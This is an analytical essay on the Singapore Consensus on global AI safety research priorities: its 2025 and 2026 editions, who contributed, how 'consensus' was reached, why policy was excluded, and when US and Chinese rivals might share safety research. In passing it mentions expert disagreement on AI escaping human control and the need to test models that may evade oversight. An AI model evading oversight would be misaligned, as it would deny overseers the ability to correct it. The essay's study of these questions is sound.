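# The Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Research and Its Exclusion of Policy

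## How the Singapore meeting came about

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a list of open technical problems in making artificial intelligence safe. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China, discussed a draft on 26 April 2025 at a one-day meeting in Singapore called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (ISE). They included university researchers, officials from several governments, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. The organisers released the finished text on 8 May. A second ISE in May 2026 led to a revised text, the 2026 edition.

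Both editions cover only technical safety research. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), the eight researchers who planned the first meeting and wrote the first draft, say in their introduction that they are "excluding AI policy research". They also write that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for AI safety, so they did not consider policy unimportant. They left out the part on which governments disagree most, and researchers from rival countries then put their names to the rest.

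### The basic terms

The 2025 edition covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. This includes the language models behind chatbots and models that handle images, video and audio. It also includes agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, for example by operating a computer. It does not include a program that only plays chess.

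Technical AI safety research is work on methods for measuring, building and overseeing AI systems so that they behave as intended. Song and colleagues divide it into three areas. Risk assessment covers methods for estimating how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it to that specification and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring a system after release and stepping in if it misbehaves. The areas form layers, so if one fails to catch a problem, another may still catch it. Engineers call this approach defence in depth.

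Governance means the rules, institutions and agreements that decide who may build or use AI, under what conditions, and who enforces them. Some topics involve both governance and technical research. Song and colleagues want researchers to work on risk thresholds, which are levels of measured capability or risk at which somebody must take a specified action. One of their examples is a model that can substantially help people mount cyberattacks. Finding out whether a model has that ability is a technical problem. Whether a developer may release it anyway, and who has the power to stop the release, are governance questions, so the scope rule (the sentence in each edition that excludes AI policy research) keeps research on them out of the text.

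An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safer. Most of these institutes can advise but cannot make rules. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and Singapore has one too. A year later, a network of the institutes included ten countries and the European Union, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. China was not a member, so the Singapore meeting brought together people whom the network did not. Contributors from the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes worked on the same text as researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

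### From Bletchley to Paris

By April 2025 governments had been meeting on advanced AI for about eighteen months. The British government convened the first global summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments there agreed to identify shared safety risks and commissioned a scientific report on the subject. Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where a smaller group of governments agreed to link their safety institutes.

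The approach changed at the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In July, Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, recalled that the French hosts did not want to focus so much on safety and preferred to talk about action (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, 2025). Many researchers who study severe risks were unhappy because the hosts had largely set threats aside in favour of hoped-for economic gains, according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

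Max Tegmark, an MIT professor on the Singapore planning committee, told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that Paris had left a "misimpression" that people disagree about AI safety. He told AFP that the mood in Singapore was exactly the opposite of the mood in Paris. Tegmark helped to run the Singapore event and heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, so his account of the mood should be discounted somewhat. The attendance of people from the leading American companies and from leading Chinese universities and laboratories is firmer evidence.

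They did so while relations between their governments were poor. In July, Teo's interviewer described what had happened since Donald Trump's return to office: very large American tariffs on Chinese goods, Chinese retaliation, and tighter American limits on chip sales to China. Companies train and run large AI models on advanced chips, so these limits also restrict what Chinese developers can build. The interviewer also mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model had come close to the leading American ones in January, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. He said American agencies were under orders not to use it.

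A declaration on AI between governments would have needed signatures from both sides of that quarrel, but the Singapore organisers did not need any because the contributors took part as individuals and did not speak for their employers or states. The organisers also did not wait for the next summit, which India was to host in February 2026.

### The report on which the Consensus builds

The scientific report that the Bletchley governments commissioned appeared on 29 January 2025, in time for Paris, under the title International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, chaired it and led a group of 96 experts. He also sat on the planning committee in Singapore. The advisory panel that Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, lists at the front had members nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the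 United Nations and the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies. China's nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who went on to contribute to the Singapore Consensus. (Song and colleagues write that 33 governments backed the report. They seem to have counted the three organisations as governments.)

An assessment of evidence addresses questions of fact about what current systems can do, what harm they have caused, how well the safeguards work and how sure anyone can be. Better data can correct any wrong answers. A list of research priorities contains a judgement about what is worth doing next. Two people can accept every finding in an assessment and still want different research, because they fear different harms or have different budgets.

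Safety testing is an example of how a finding suited to an assessment can lead to a call for research. Researchers have found that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple choices in experimental design. Song and colleagues cite this finding and call for better metrology (the science of measurement) for AI, so that tests become precise and repeatable, and for secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without exposing it to theft. They tie their chapter on risk assessment to the matching chapter of Bengio's report, and also draw on existing research agendas from companies, universities and government bodies.

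Bengio's report also held back on policy. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), states that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. A text on AI safety backed by many governments could thus already avoid recommending policy. The Singapore scope rule goes further. Under the condition in Bengio's report, an author could compare three ways of licensing AI developers as long as they endorsed none of them, but the Singapore rule excludes the comparison too.

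### The day and its date

After a welcome from the hosts, Bengio opened the Singapore meeting with a keynote on the report. Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) lists one session for each area of research, with development before lunch, then risk assessment, then control. The three sessions totalled four hours, plus an hour of smaller group discussions. That is not much time for a list this broad, so much of the work on the text must have been done in writing, both before the meeting and in the twelve days between it and publication.

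The date was almost certainly chosen because of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning gatherings, which ran in Singapore from 24 to 28 April 2025. The safety meeting took place on Saturday 26 April. Smart Nation Singapore's *Singapore AI Research Week 2025* (2025), a government programme of events, lists the meeting as part of a week "held in parallel with ICLR 2025". In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) said that some 8,500 people had come for ICLR, so it made sense to organise the research week as well, and thanked her audience for being part of it. Neither source gives ICLR as the reason for choosing 26 April in particular, so this is an inference, though a safe one.

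The arrangement was also practical, because many of the people the organisers wanted would be in the city anyway. This may have skewed attendance towards people who build and test AI systems, although several governance specialists came too. Singapore held a general election exactly a week later, apparently by coincidence, and Teo mentioned it with the words "as it turns out".

### What Singapore wanted

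The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, organised the meeting with support from Teo's ministry, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. It was the second in a series. The first, in December 2023, produced 12 questions about the future of AI, many of which, Teo said, concerned governance and safety.

Singapore could invite both sides because it had working relations with the United States and China. In her opening speech Teo mentioned work with the United States to align the two countries' approaches to AI governance, and a 2024 dialogue with China that covered AI safety, among other topics. In July she added that Singapore had mapped its own method of assessing AI risk against the American one and ran a standing dialogue on technology with each government. Singapore was already presenting itself as neutral in October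 2024, when Chan Chun Sing, then education minister, said he wanted people to see the country as a "trusted and neutral place" for collaboration on AI. Chia (2024), in *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration*, also reports that Chan had challenged a local university to have the best American and Chinese models working side by side.

This neutrality is meant to protect Singapore's access to advanced technology. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI* (2026), Teo explained that Singapore needs to remain a "trusted node", meaning a country that others will keep supplying with their most sophisticated technology because they do not expect anyone there to misuse it. She described the policy as consistently "pro-Singapore", sometimes in line with one power's choices and sometimes with another's.

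Singapore also has an economic interest in AI safety. It wants to become a leading centre for AI but cannot outspend the largest countries. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo told the second exchange that Singapore therefore competes on trust, offering companies and researchers a place where people understand the risks and have protections in place. She also worried about dependence on systems that a few foreign companies control and that Singapore cannot fully inspect. She said small countries cannot steer AI development individually, but together they can influence norms and standards. IMDA (2025) had already presented the 2025 edition, in a press release that June, as one of the ways in which Singapore was "influencing global norms for AI".

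Teo gave her two 2026 speeches after the first meeting had gone well, when it was easy to fit the meeting into a strategy. Chan's remarks and Teo's opening speech are better evidence of what the government wanted beforehand. In the opening speech, Teo told participants that they would discuss "how to translate AI safety research into real, effective policy". She said critical research often fails to reach policy discussions for lack of pathways between the two. The speech fits awkwardly with the text the organisers published twelve days later, which excludes policy research.

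The most likely explanation is that the host saw the list as material for policy discussions it would hold elsewhere. Teo had said so in the speech, calling the day's work a bridge to a meeting of digital ministers a month later. She chaired that closed-door meeting on 28 May, with ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations. Technical experts presented the three research areas to them. Teo (2025) reports in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* that the participants acknowledged the Consensus as an important document for future conversations among governments, companies and researchers. Teo was both chair and host, and her polite wording does not commit anyone to anything.

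Singapore had been working separately on AI governance for years. It published a governance framework for companies in 2019 and led the writing of a guide on AI governance and ethics for the ten members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article about the Consensus that IMDA officials wrote for the OECD's AI website, notes that Southeast Asia must also seek agreement on areas of governance beyond the research priorities. It assigns that work to ASEAN's working group on AI, which Singapore chairs and which does not include the United States or China.

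## What kind of agreement the word "consensus" describes

No government or company signed the Singapore Consensus, and neither did its listed contributors. Song and colleagues (2025) noted beside the list of contributors that they express their views "in their individual capacities", and the second edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), repeats this. The word "consensus" therefore refers to agreement among individuals who took part in a consultation.

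A name in the list shows that the person took part. Song and colleagues describe it as a list of conference participants "who contributed", and neither edition states that every contributor endorses every item. Someone who commented on one paragraph would be listed the same way as someone who reworked a chapter. Nobody committed to doing any of the research, paying for it or sharing the results. The 2025 edition mentions a stricter arrangement, the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that company heads and researchers signed in 2023. Each signatory endorsed that exact sentence.

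These light terms made it easy to take part, since contributors probably did not need their employers to clear the text. They also mean that a staff member's contribution does not commit OpenAI or the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the text. The hosts sometimes describe the agreement more strongly. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, says the Consensus reflects the shared priorities of over 100 experts, but a list of participants cannot establish that they share those priorities.

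After the quarrel in Paris, there was a reason to prefer a word as strong as "consensus". Tegmark said in Euronews that the Singapore government "was clever to say yes, there is an agreement" (Davies, 2025). By 2026 the wording was stronger still, with Bengio and colleagues calling the text "a scientific consensus" on research priorities. That phrase normally describes a finding that specialists have tested in many ways, such as the link between smoking and cancer. The authority of a list of research priorities depends instead on who made it and how.

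### How the writers arrived at the text

In 2025 a planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft that combined the International AI Safety Report with 13 other research agendas and frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British safety institute and the US standards agency NIST. The committee sent the draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds in response to written comments and discussion at the meeting.

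Song and colleagues say they tried to include topics and terms that researchers in universities, companies and civil society suggested. They did not try to settle arguments over words. "Alignment", for instance, has many definitions in the field, some incompatible, so they adopted a working one (ensuring that AI behaves as intended) without claiming that their definitions were better than others.

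The second edition began as an update of the first. Its writers sent the text to a steering committee and all the participants, and again revised it after written and spoken comments. The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026 (IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives 17 to 19 May), and the text is dated July, so the writers had at least six weeks after the meeting, compared with twelve days in 2025.

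The 2026 edition also has a second part, the companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. This report describes an "extensive peer-review process" in which the committee, the participants and some other experts commented. Peer review usually means review by people who did not contribute to the work. Many of these reviewers did contribute, so "consultation", a word the report also uses, fits better.

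Neither edition mentions a vote, signatures or a way to register dissent when describing its process, and neither defines how much support counts as "broad" agreement. Neither includes the comments or earlier drafts, so an outsider cannot tell which topics were dropped or at whose request. In practice, the drafters decided when they had answered an objection.

Some of those people also worked on the International AI Safety Report. The report lists Sören Mindermann, one of three lead writers of the 2026 edition of the Consensus, as scientific adviser to the chair, and Stephen Casper, another lead writer, as an author. Stephen Clare, whom China Daily describes as a lead writer of the report, contributed to the 2026 Consensus. Because of this overlap, the Consensus does not independently confirm the report where the two agree.

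### Who took part

The counts below include everyone listed in each edition as a committee member, writer or contributor, once each. They leave out five people who appear in the 2026 edition only as secretariat staff, because the 2025 edition has no such heading. Each person is counted under the first employer beside their name and the country where that employer has its headquarters, whatever their nationality, so Google DeepMind staff count under the United Kingdom.

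State-funded laboratories count as research institutes. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) counts as a government body because it belongs to China's industry ministry. Some classifications are judgement calls, so a difference of two or three people means little.

| Type of body | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 47 | 34 |
| Company or industry body | 20 | 21 |
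| Government or intergovernmental body | 21 | 17 |
| Civil society | 25 | 37 |
| Unclear | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 113 | 115 |

| Headquarters | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 30 |
| Singapore | 21 | 28 |
| Mainland China | 15 | 21 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 7 |
| Canada | 8 | 3 |
| France | 4 | 3 |
| Other, international or unclear | 9 | 23 |
| Total | 113 | 115 |

The organisers count 11 countries at the first meeting and 13 at the second but do not explain how they counted. The 2025 list covers only ten countries when counted by employer. Euronews includes the European Union among the 11, which may account for the difference.

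Part of the growth in civil society comes from changes in people's listed affiliations. Tegmark is listed under MIT in 2025 and the Future of Life Institute in 2026, and Dan Hendrycks moves from the developer xAI to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The rest is a real increase. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute has six people in the count, as many as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft together. A year earlier those five companies and xAI had 11. An organisation that campaigns on extreme risks therefore has more people in the 2026 count than any leading Western developer. Its ideas were already in the 2025 edition, which includes a diagram of what makes AI hard to control, taken from an essay by the institute's executive director.

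The two lists also contain largely different people, with just under a third of those on the 2025 list returning in 2026. None of the six people from the big Western developers on the 2026 list is on the earlier one. This fits with the notice about individual capacities, since a company with a settled position on the text would probably have sent someone back to defend it.

No American federal body appears in either list. The only American official in the 2025 list worked for New York City's technology office, and the 2026 list has no identifiable official from any level of American government. Federal officials may still have attended without contributing to the text. Wancore's *Singapore's Vision for AI Safety Bridges the US-China Divide*, a copy of a WIRED report, includes experts from the American safety institute among the 2025 participants. But the federal government has no visible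 part in the document, apart from the NIST framework among its sources.

Thirteen of the 15 Chinese contributors in 2025 came from universities and laboratories, eight of them from Tsinghua University and five from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The other two worked for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation. No contributor came from a company in mainland China, although Chinese companies were building some of the world's strongest models.

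That changed in 2026. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the smaller firm RealAI each have one contributor, and CAICT has two. This is probably because the companion report draws on how companies build and run agents, so its writers needed people from companies that do so. DeepSeek is in neither list.

Chinese state involvement is harder to classify. Britain has one safety institute, whose staff can attend as its representatives. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began in February 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), and its Chinese name describes it as a research network. Nobody in either list appears under its name. The Chinese contributors from CAICT and the Academy of Sciences work for the state, but the notice about individual capacities applies to them too. Their presence suggests that Beijing did not object to their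 attending, but not that it approved the text.

The steering committee shows the same movement. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee stayed, and six people joined them:

- Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore
- Lee Wan Sie of IMDA
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI
- Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
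- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory

The first committee consisted entirely of academics. The second also has an official of the host government, one person from industry and two from civil society. Two of the first committee's eight members were from Chinese institutions, compared with five of the second's 14.

Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and two IMDA officials coordinated the 2025 edition. None of them worked for a Chinese organisation. In 2026 Tegmark and Lee sat only on the committee, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI became a lead writer with Casper and Mindermann. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng joined the wider writing team of seven. Who the writers are matters more than the totals in the tables because, in a process without votes, they have the most influence over what counts as "broad" agreement.

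### Agreement without a ranking

In the conclusion of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that contributors do not all agree on how best to prioritise the research objectives, an admission absent from the 2025 introduction. They also report a "high level of agreement" on priorities and some unspecified points of disagreement. These statements are compatible if the contributors agreed on which topics to list but disagreed about their order.

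Funders need a ranking of research priorities, which the Singapore Consensus does not provide. Suppose one agency spends its whole $10 million budget on studying the internal workings of models, while another spends the same sum on monitoring agents after release. Both can truthfully say they followed the Singapore Consensus. The document shows that both choices are mainstream, but not which is better, or whether either project deserves the money more than a third one from the same list.

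The list is also long, with 13 numbered sections in each edition and many separate topics inside them, from filtering training data to mathematical proofs about computer code. The longer the list, the less it means for a topic to be on it. Some topics even reflect opposing strategies. The 2025 edition includes research on systems with little autonomy, or with deliberately limited knowledge or intelligence, and on keeping control of very powerful systems that may resist it. Someone who thinks developers should avoid building very powerful systems and someone who thinks they should build and supervise them would each find their preferred research there, and both could contribute to the text without conceding anything.

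The 2026 edition offers a partial ranking. Its summary lists three needs as critical in light of the past year: preventing and withstanding misuse, improving the safety of models that anyone can download, and testing models that may evade oversight. Bengio and colleagues do not explain who chose these three or how many contributors would have chosen the same ones.

Disagreement about facts can make agreement on research easier. Experts disagree, for example, on whether AI systems might escape human control. In the first International AI Safety Report, which Song and colleagues quote, some experts consider this implausible in the next several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be so great. Song and colleagues conclude that the field needs better methods of assessing the risk. A sceptic can support that research expecting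 it to show that the worry is exaggerated, and a pessimist can support it for the opposite reason. Their agreement about what to measure is not evidence that experts agree about the danger.

### Three other ways of agreeing

According to China Daily, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which committed them to cooperate on research, risk assessment and mitigation. Declarations of this type are usually vague, because every government must accept every word, and they are rarely legally binding. But a government that signs one has taken a public position, and others can reproach it for acting differently. The Singapore Consensus is far more specific about research, but it gives nobody grounds to reproach a government that acts differently.

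At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists assess the published research and write long reports. Delegates from the member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with scientists present to keep it faithful to the full report. Delegates sometimes get the wording softened, but governments that have approved the summary find it hard to dispute the science later.

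No government went through the Singapore text in this way, so Washington and Beijing can both ignore the result without consequence. The IPCC also states its level of confidence in many of its findings, so readers can see where the evidence is thin, whereas the Singapore editions give no measure of support for their priorities.

An expert report can also publish disagreement, as the passage on loss of control does by giving the range of opinion. The Singapore Consensus quotes that passage when discussing the risk, but it doesn't report the range of opinion on its own list of topics. The writers could easily have done so, for example by asking each participant to pick five topics and printing the totals.

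### What one strong objection could do

What the surviving text shows about expert opinion depends on how easily a participant could remove an item. Suppose the writers had deleted any item to which even one of 100 participants strongly objected. If 5 per cent of experts in the field strongly oppose a topic, and the participants are a random sample of them, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If 1 per cent oppose it, the chance is about 37 per cent. Under this rule, an item's survival would be good evidence that very few experts think the topic worthless or harmful.

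If "consensus" means that no participant objected, an item's inclusion would not show that many experts think it important. The document would keep an item that all 100 participants consider mildly useful and drop one that 95 consider the most urgent in the field but five reject. Omissions would also reveal little about expert opinion in general, because colleagues from one company or country are likely to share the same sensitivities, and an objection from any one of them would be enough to remove an item.

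Treating silence as agreement assumes that participants read the whole draft and spoke up when they disagreed. The document is so broad that many probably read closely only the parts they knew about, so their silence on the rest is weak evidence that they agreed with it.

The Singapore Consensus may instead include most of what people proposed. Its stated aim of including suggestions and the length of its list both support this reading. If so, an item's presence would show only that somebody wanted it and that nobody objected strongly enough to get it removed.

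Both editions of the Singapore Consensus include research on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into chips that can show or limit what is computed on them. Song and colleagues describe their use in monitoring who is running what, where and how much. A Chinese participant had an obvious reason to object, since the United States could use such functions to enforce its limits on chip sales. Either nobody objected strongly to research on the topic, or an objection was not enough to remove it. Either way, the drafting did not remove everything that was politically sensitive.

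At most, the procedure supports the conclusion that few of the people consulted thought any listed topic was a waste of effort. The 2026 summary makes a stronger claim, that these problems are "of top priority". We can't infer what the contributors thought of policy research from its absence, because the scope rule excluded the subject before anyone could propose it.

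## Why competitors might share safety research

An American laboratory and a Chinese one can agree that a problem deserves research and still keep their results from each other. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus claim that rivals have selfish reasons to share some results. Song and colleagues call these "areas of mutual interest", a term that in the 2025 edition covers research products and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely, even with competitors. The first example is a carefully defined risk threshold.

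The 2026 edition changed the definition to research products and information on which developers can collaborate with minimal downside risk. This is a weaker claim, because a developer that would lose almost nothing by sharing a testing method may still not bother to document it and get the lawyers to agree. The 2026 summary also makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could include much of what a company knows about its own models.

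Song and colleagues write that "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur", because the incidents would harm everyone. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a company can win customers when a competitor's product fails. The argument for sharing safety research works only if the harm spreads well beyond the company that caused it and the shared knowledge has little use outside safety.

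### The comparison with aviation

As an example of mutual interest, both editions of the Singapore Consensus cite Boeing and Airbus, which compete for airliner orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. The comparison partly fits AI. A crash frightens passengers who never check who built the aircraft, so each manufacturer has a stake in the other's safety record. The 2026 edition similarly argues that a few well-known AI incidents anywhere can create enough unease to hold the technology back everywhere. Much of what engineers learn from a crash, such as how a sensor fails in ice, also won't help a competitor build a cheaper aircraft.

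However, Boeing and Airbus share information partly because of regulation. Regulators must certify a type of airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it, and they can ground it later. International rules require the country where an airliner crashes to investigate, and entitle the country where the aircraft was designed to take part. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing had left the flight-control software involved in both crashes out of the pilots' manual. Even in a heavily regulated industry, Boeing's interest in a good safety record had not been enough to make it tell pilots about the software.

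No international body has such powers over AI. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but a company often does not have to disclose model misbehavior it finds in internal tests.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) traces aviation safety to local and national concerns about particular carriers, with international certification frameworks coming later. It describes a similar order in nuclear power, where the accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements within the United States before it contributed to international standards. The aviation example of competitors sharing safety knowledge therefore comes from an industry shaped by strong regulation, and the scope rule excludes research on regulation.

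Boeing and Airbus also come from allied countries, so nuclear weapons provide a closer precedent for the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, in the early 1960s. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

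### Four risks of cooperating

Bucknall and colleagues examined how far AI safety research can be separated from secrets as easily as those early locks were. Their paper is the main source both editions cite for areas of mutual interest. Five of its 22 authors, including Bengio and Mindermann, also appear in the 2025 edition, so it is not independent support. None of the 22 lists a Chinese institution, which is a weakness in a paper on what rivals could share, because researchers in China may worry about different leaks.

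The paper distinguishes two forms of cooperation, coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, as ministers did in a joint statement at the Seoul summit. They collaborate when they do the work together, as the American and British safety institutes did in jointly testing a model. By these definitions, the Singapore Consensus is at most coordination.

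Rivals have cooperated on strategic technology for several reasons, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Some dangers cross borders and no country can handle them alone, which is why China and the United States agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Cooperation can also make a rival more predictable. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory using sensors of an agreed resolution. Countries also cooperate to share costs, as they did on the International Space Station, which cost more than one country wanted to pay.

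The paper then sets out four risks of cooperating on AI safety:

- The research could make AI systems more capable in general, including in harmful ways. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It was meant to make models safer, but it also improves their performance.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up, through the results themselves or through access to people and equipment.
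- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software.

Countries already have rules for research with foreign partners. Universities may have to check a collaborator against sanctions lists, look into military links and consult export control lists. Bucknall and colleagues found that few of these tools cover the details of a particular technology, so a researcher can follow all of them and still not know whether a given piece of safety work is sensitive.

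### Which research is easiest to share

Bucknall and colleagues considered the four risks in four areas of research. The table below condenses their reasoning.

| Area | Example | Main danger | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware or security; a partner hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Parties check only claims they already know about, and develop the tools in the open |
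| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries push standards that favour their own companies | Parties write down what they all know already |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build stronger or harmful systems, or tampers with it | All parties can watch what happens on a shared system |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can mount cyberattacks | Testing techniques improve the rival's models, or tests reveal national secrets | Parties keep to less sensitive subjects, such as biased answers |

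They judged verification mechanisms and protocols to be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but they did not advise against cooperating on the latter two.

Verification is a good candidate for sharing because it usually checks a claim rather than uncovering anything new. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verification tool confirms or refutes that claim, whereas an assessment would involve finding out what data the developer had used. The tool therefore need not add much to what the parties know about building models. One exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, because the proof may reveal properties that the developers had not noticed.

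Protocols are one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider easiest to share, because they record existing knowledge. Countries can agree on what a developer should report after an accident without anyone describing how a model works. But protocols are also the area closest to governance, and the paper warns that they could be "more politicised" than the other three, since they may become binding and countries use standards to help their own industries. World Trade Organization rules, for example, require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. According to the paper, Chinese actors have used this requirement to justify imposing standards on foreign companies after pushing those standards through an international body. The paper treats such misuse as the exception.

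Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A partner can run safety experiments on a shared cluster one week and train a dangerous model on it the next. Some infrastructure is much safer to share, including the testing software that the British safety institute and Singapore have each released.

Sharing evaluation methods can help competitors because evaluation relies on elicitation, which means drawing out the most that a model can do so that testers do not underestimate it. Researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built this into their models' standing instructions. A tester who shares such a technique also shares a way to improve models. Even a precise test for a dangerous ability can help a rival, because anyone trying to build that ability can use it to measure progress.

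The ranking reflects the judgement of Bucknall and colleagues, who did not set out to compare the benefits of cooperation in each area, so an area could be safe to share but of little use to anyone. The ranking also only partly matches the Singapore text. Song and colleagues name certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas for cooperation, and cite Bucknall and colleagues for all of them. But risk evaluations are in one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues rank as harder. The word "certain" could limit this to safer kinds of evaluation, such as tests for false answers or research on the theory of testing. But tests of cyberattack skills are among the most valuable for preventing severe harm and among the hardest to share.

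### Who pays for knowledge that everyone can use

Blomquist and colleagues treat AI safety as a possible global public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can be kept from benefiting. A stable climate is an example. A satellite network also serves many users at once, but its owner can shut people out, so economists call it a club good.

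Public goods tend to attract too little money. A company that spends $100 million on making its models safer bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public. Each company or country is tempted to wait for others to pay, which economists call free-riding. Governments may also hold back because they fear a rival will spend its money on stronger AI instead. Mutual interest in sharing solves only part of this problem, since two companies may both be willing to publish a finished method even if neither wants to pay to develop it.

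Who needs to contribute depends on the kind of safety problem, a distinction Blomquist and colleagues take from work on other public goods. A new mathematical technique for proving that software is safe might need only one successful team, after which everyone, including rivals, could use it. Basic monitoring has to be adequate in every country, because an accident in the one with the weakest safeguards could harm the others. Good monitoring in America would do little about a badly monitored system in China, or the reverse. Common standards for safety assessment need broad participation, or developers may move to places with lighter rules.

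They also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures can make AI systems more powerful or require powerful systems to work. They count content monitoring, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms among the work that can be separated from capabilities, but not reliability improvements or research on aligning models. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is hard to place. They give it as an example of the paradox, but later include interpretability tools among the work that can be credibly separated.

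Sixteen people wrote the report, including researchers at Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. According to a note in it, authorship does not imply agreement with every point. The sixteen worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility could let the few companies and countries that build the most advanced systems avoid their own.

### A worked example

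Bucknall and colleagues concentrate on what a country might lose by sharing. A simple inequality brings in what it might gain. Suppose a country already has a method that would make a rival's AI safer. On a narrow view of its interests, it should share the method if

(fall in the rival's accident probability) × (harm) × (share of the harm that crosses borders) > competitive cost of sharing.

The left side is the harm that the sharing country can expect to avoid. The right side is what it loses if the rival's systems become stronger or the rival's companies win customers. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that an accident would cause $200 billion of harm and that a quarter of it, $50 billion, would fall on the sharing country. Each percentage point cut from the rival's accident probability would then reduce that country's expected harm by $0.5 billion.

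| What the country could share | Fall in accident probability | Harm avoided | Cost of sharing | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 0.5 points | $0.25 billion | $0.1 billion | Yes |
| A verification tool | 2 points | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | Yes |
| An elicitation technique | 3 points | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | No |

Whether a country should share incident reports depends on how much of the harm crosses borders. If only 5 per cent did, the harm avoided would fall to $0.05 billion and the country should keep the reports to itself. The break-even point is 10 per cent. A report on a model that helped someone attack software used worldwide would be well above that point, but a report on a chatbot that gave bad advice about local tax law would be below it.

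This assumes that a government decides whether to share. If the company that holds the reports would bear only 1 per cent of the $50 billion, its expected gain from sharing is $2.5 million, against the same cost of $100 million. It would therefore not share them, although its country would be better off if it did. Song and colleagues define mutual interest by what developers would find in their own interest, and on these numbers sharing incident reports does not meet that definition. Aviation deals with the same conflict by making investigation compulsory. Less information is available about AI incidents because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, existing databases rely on news articles.

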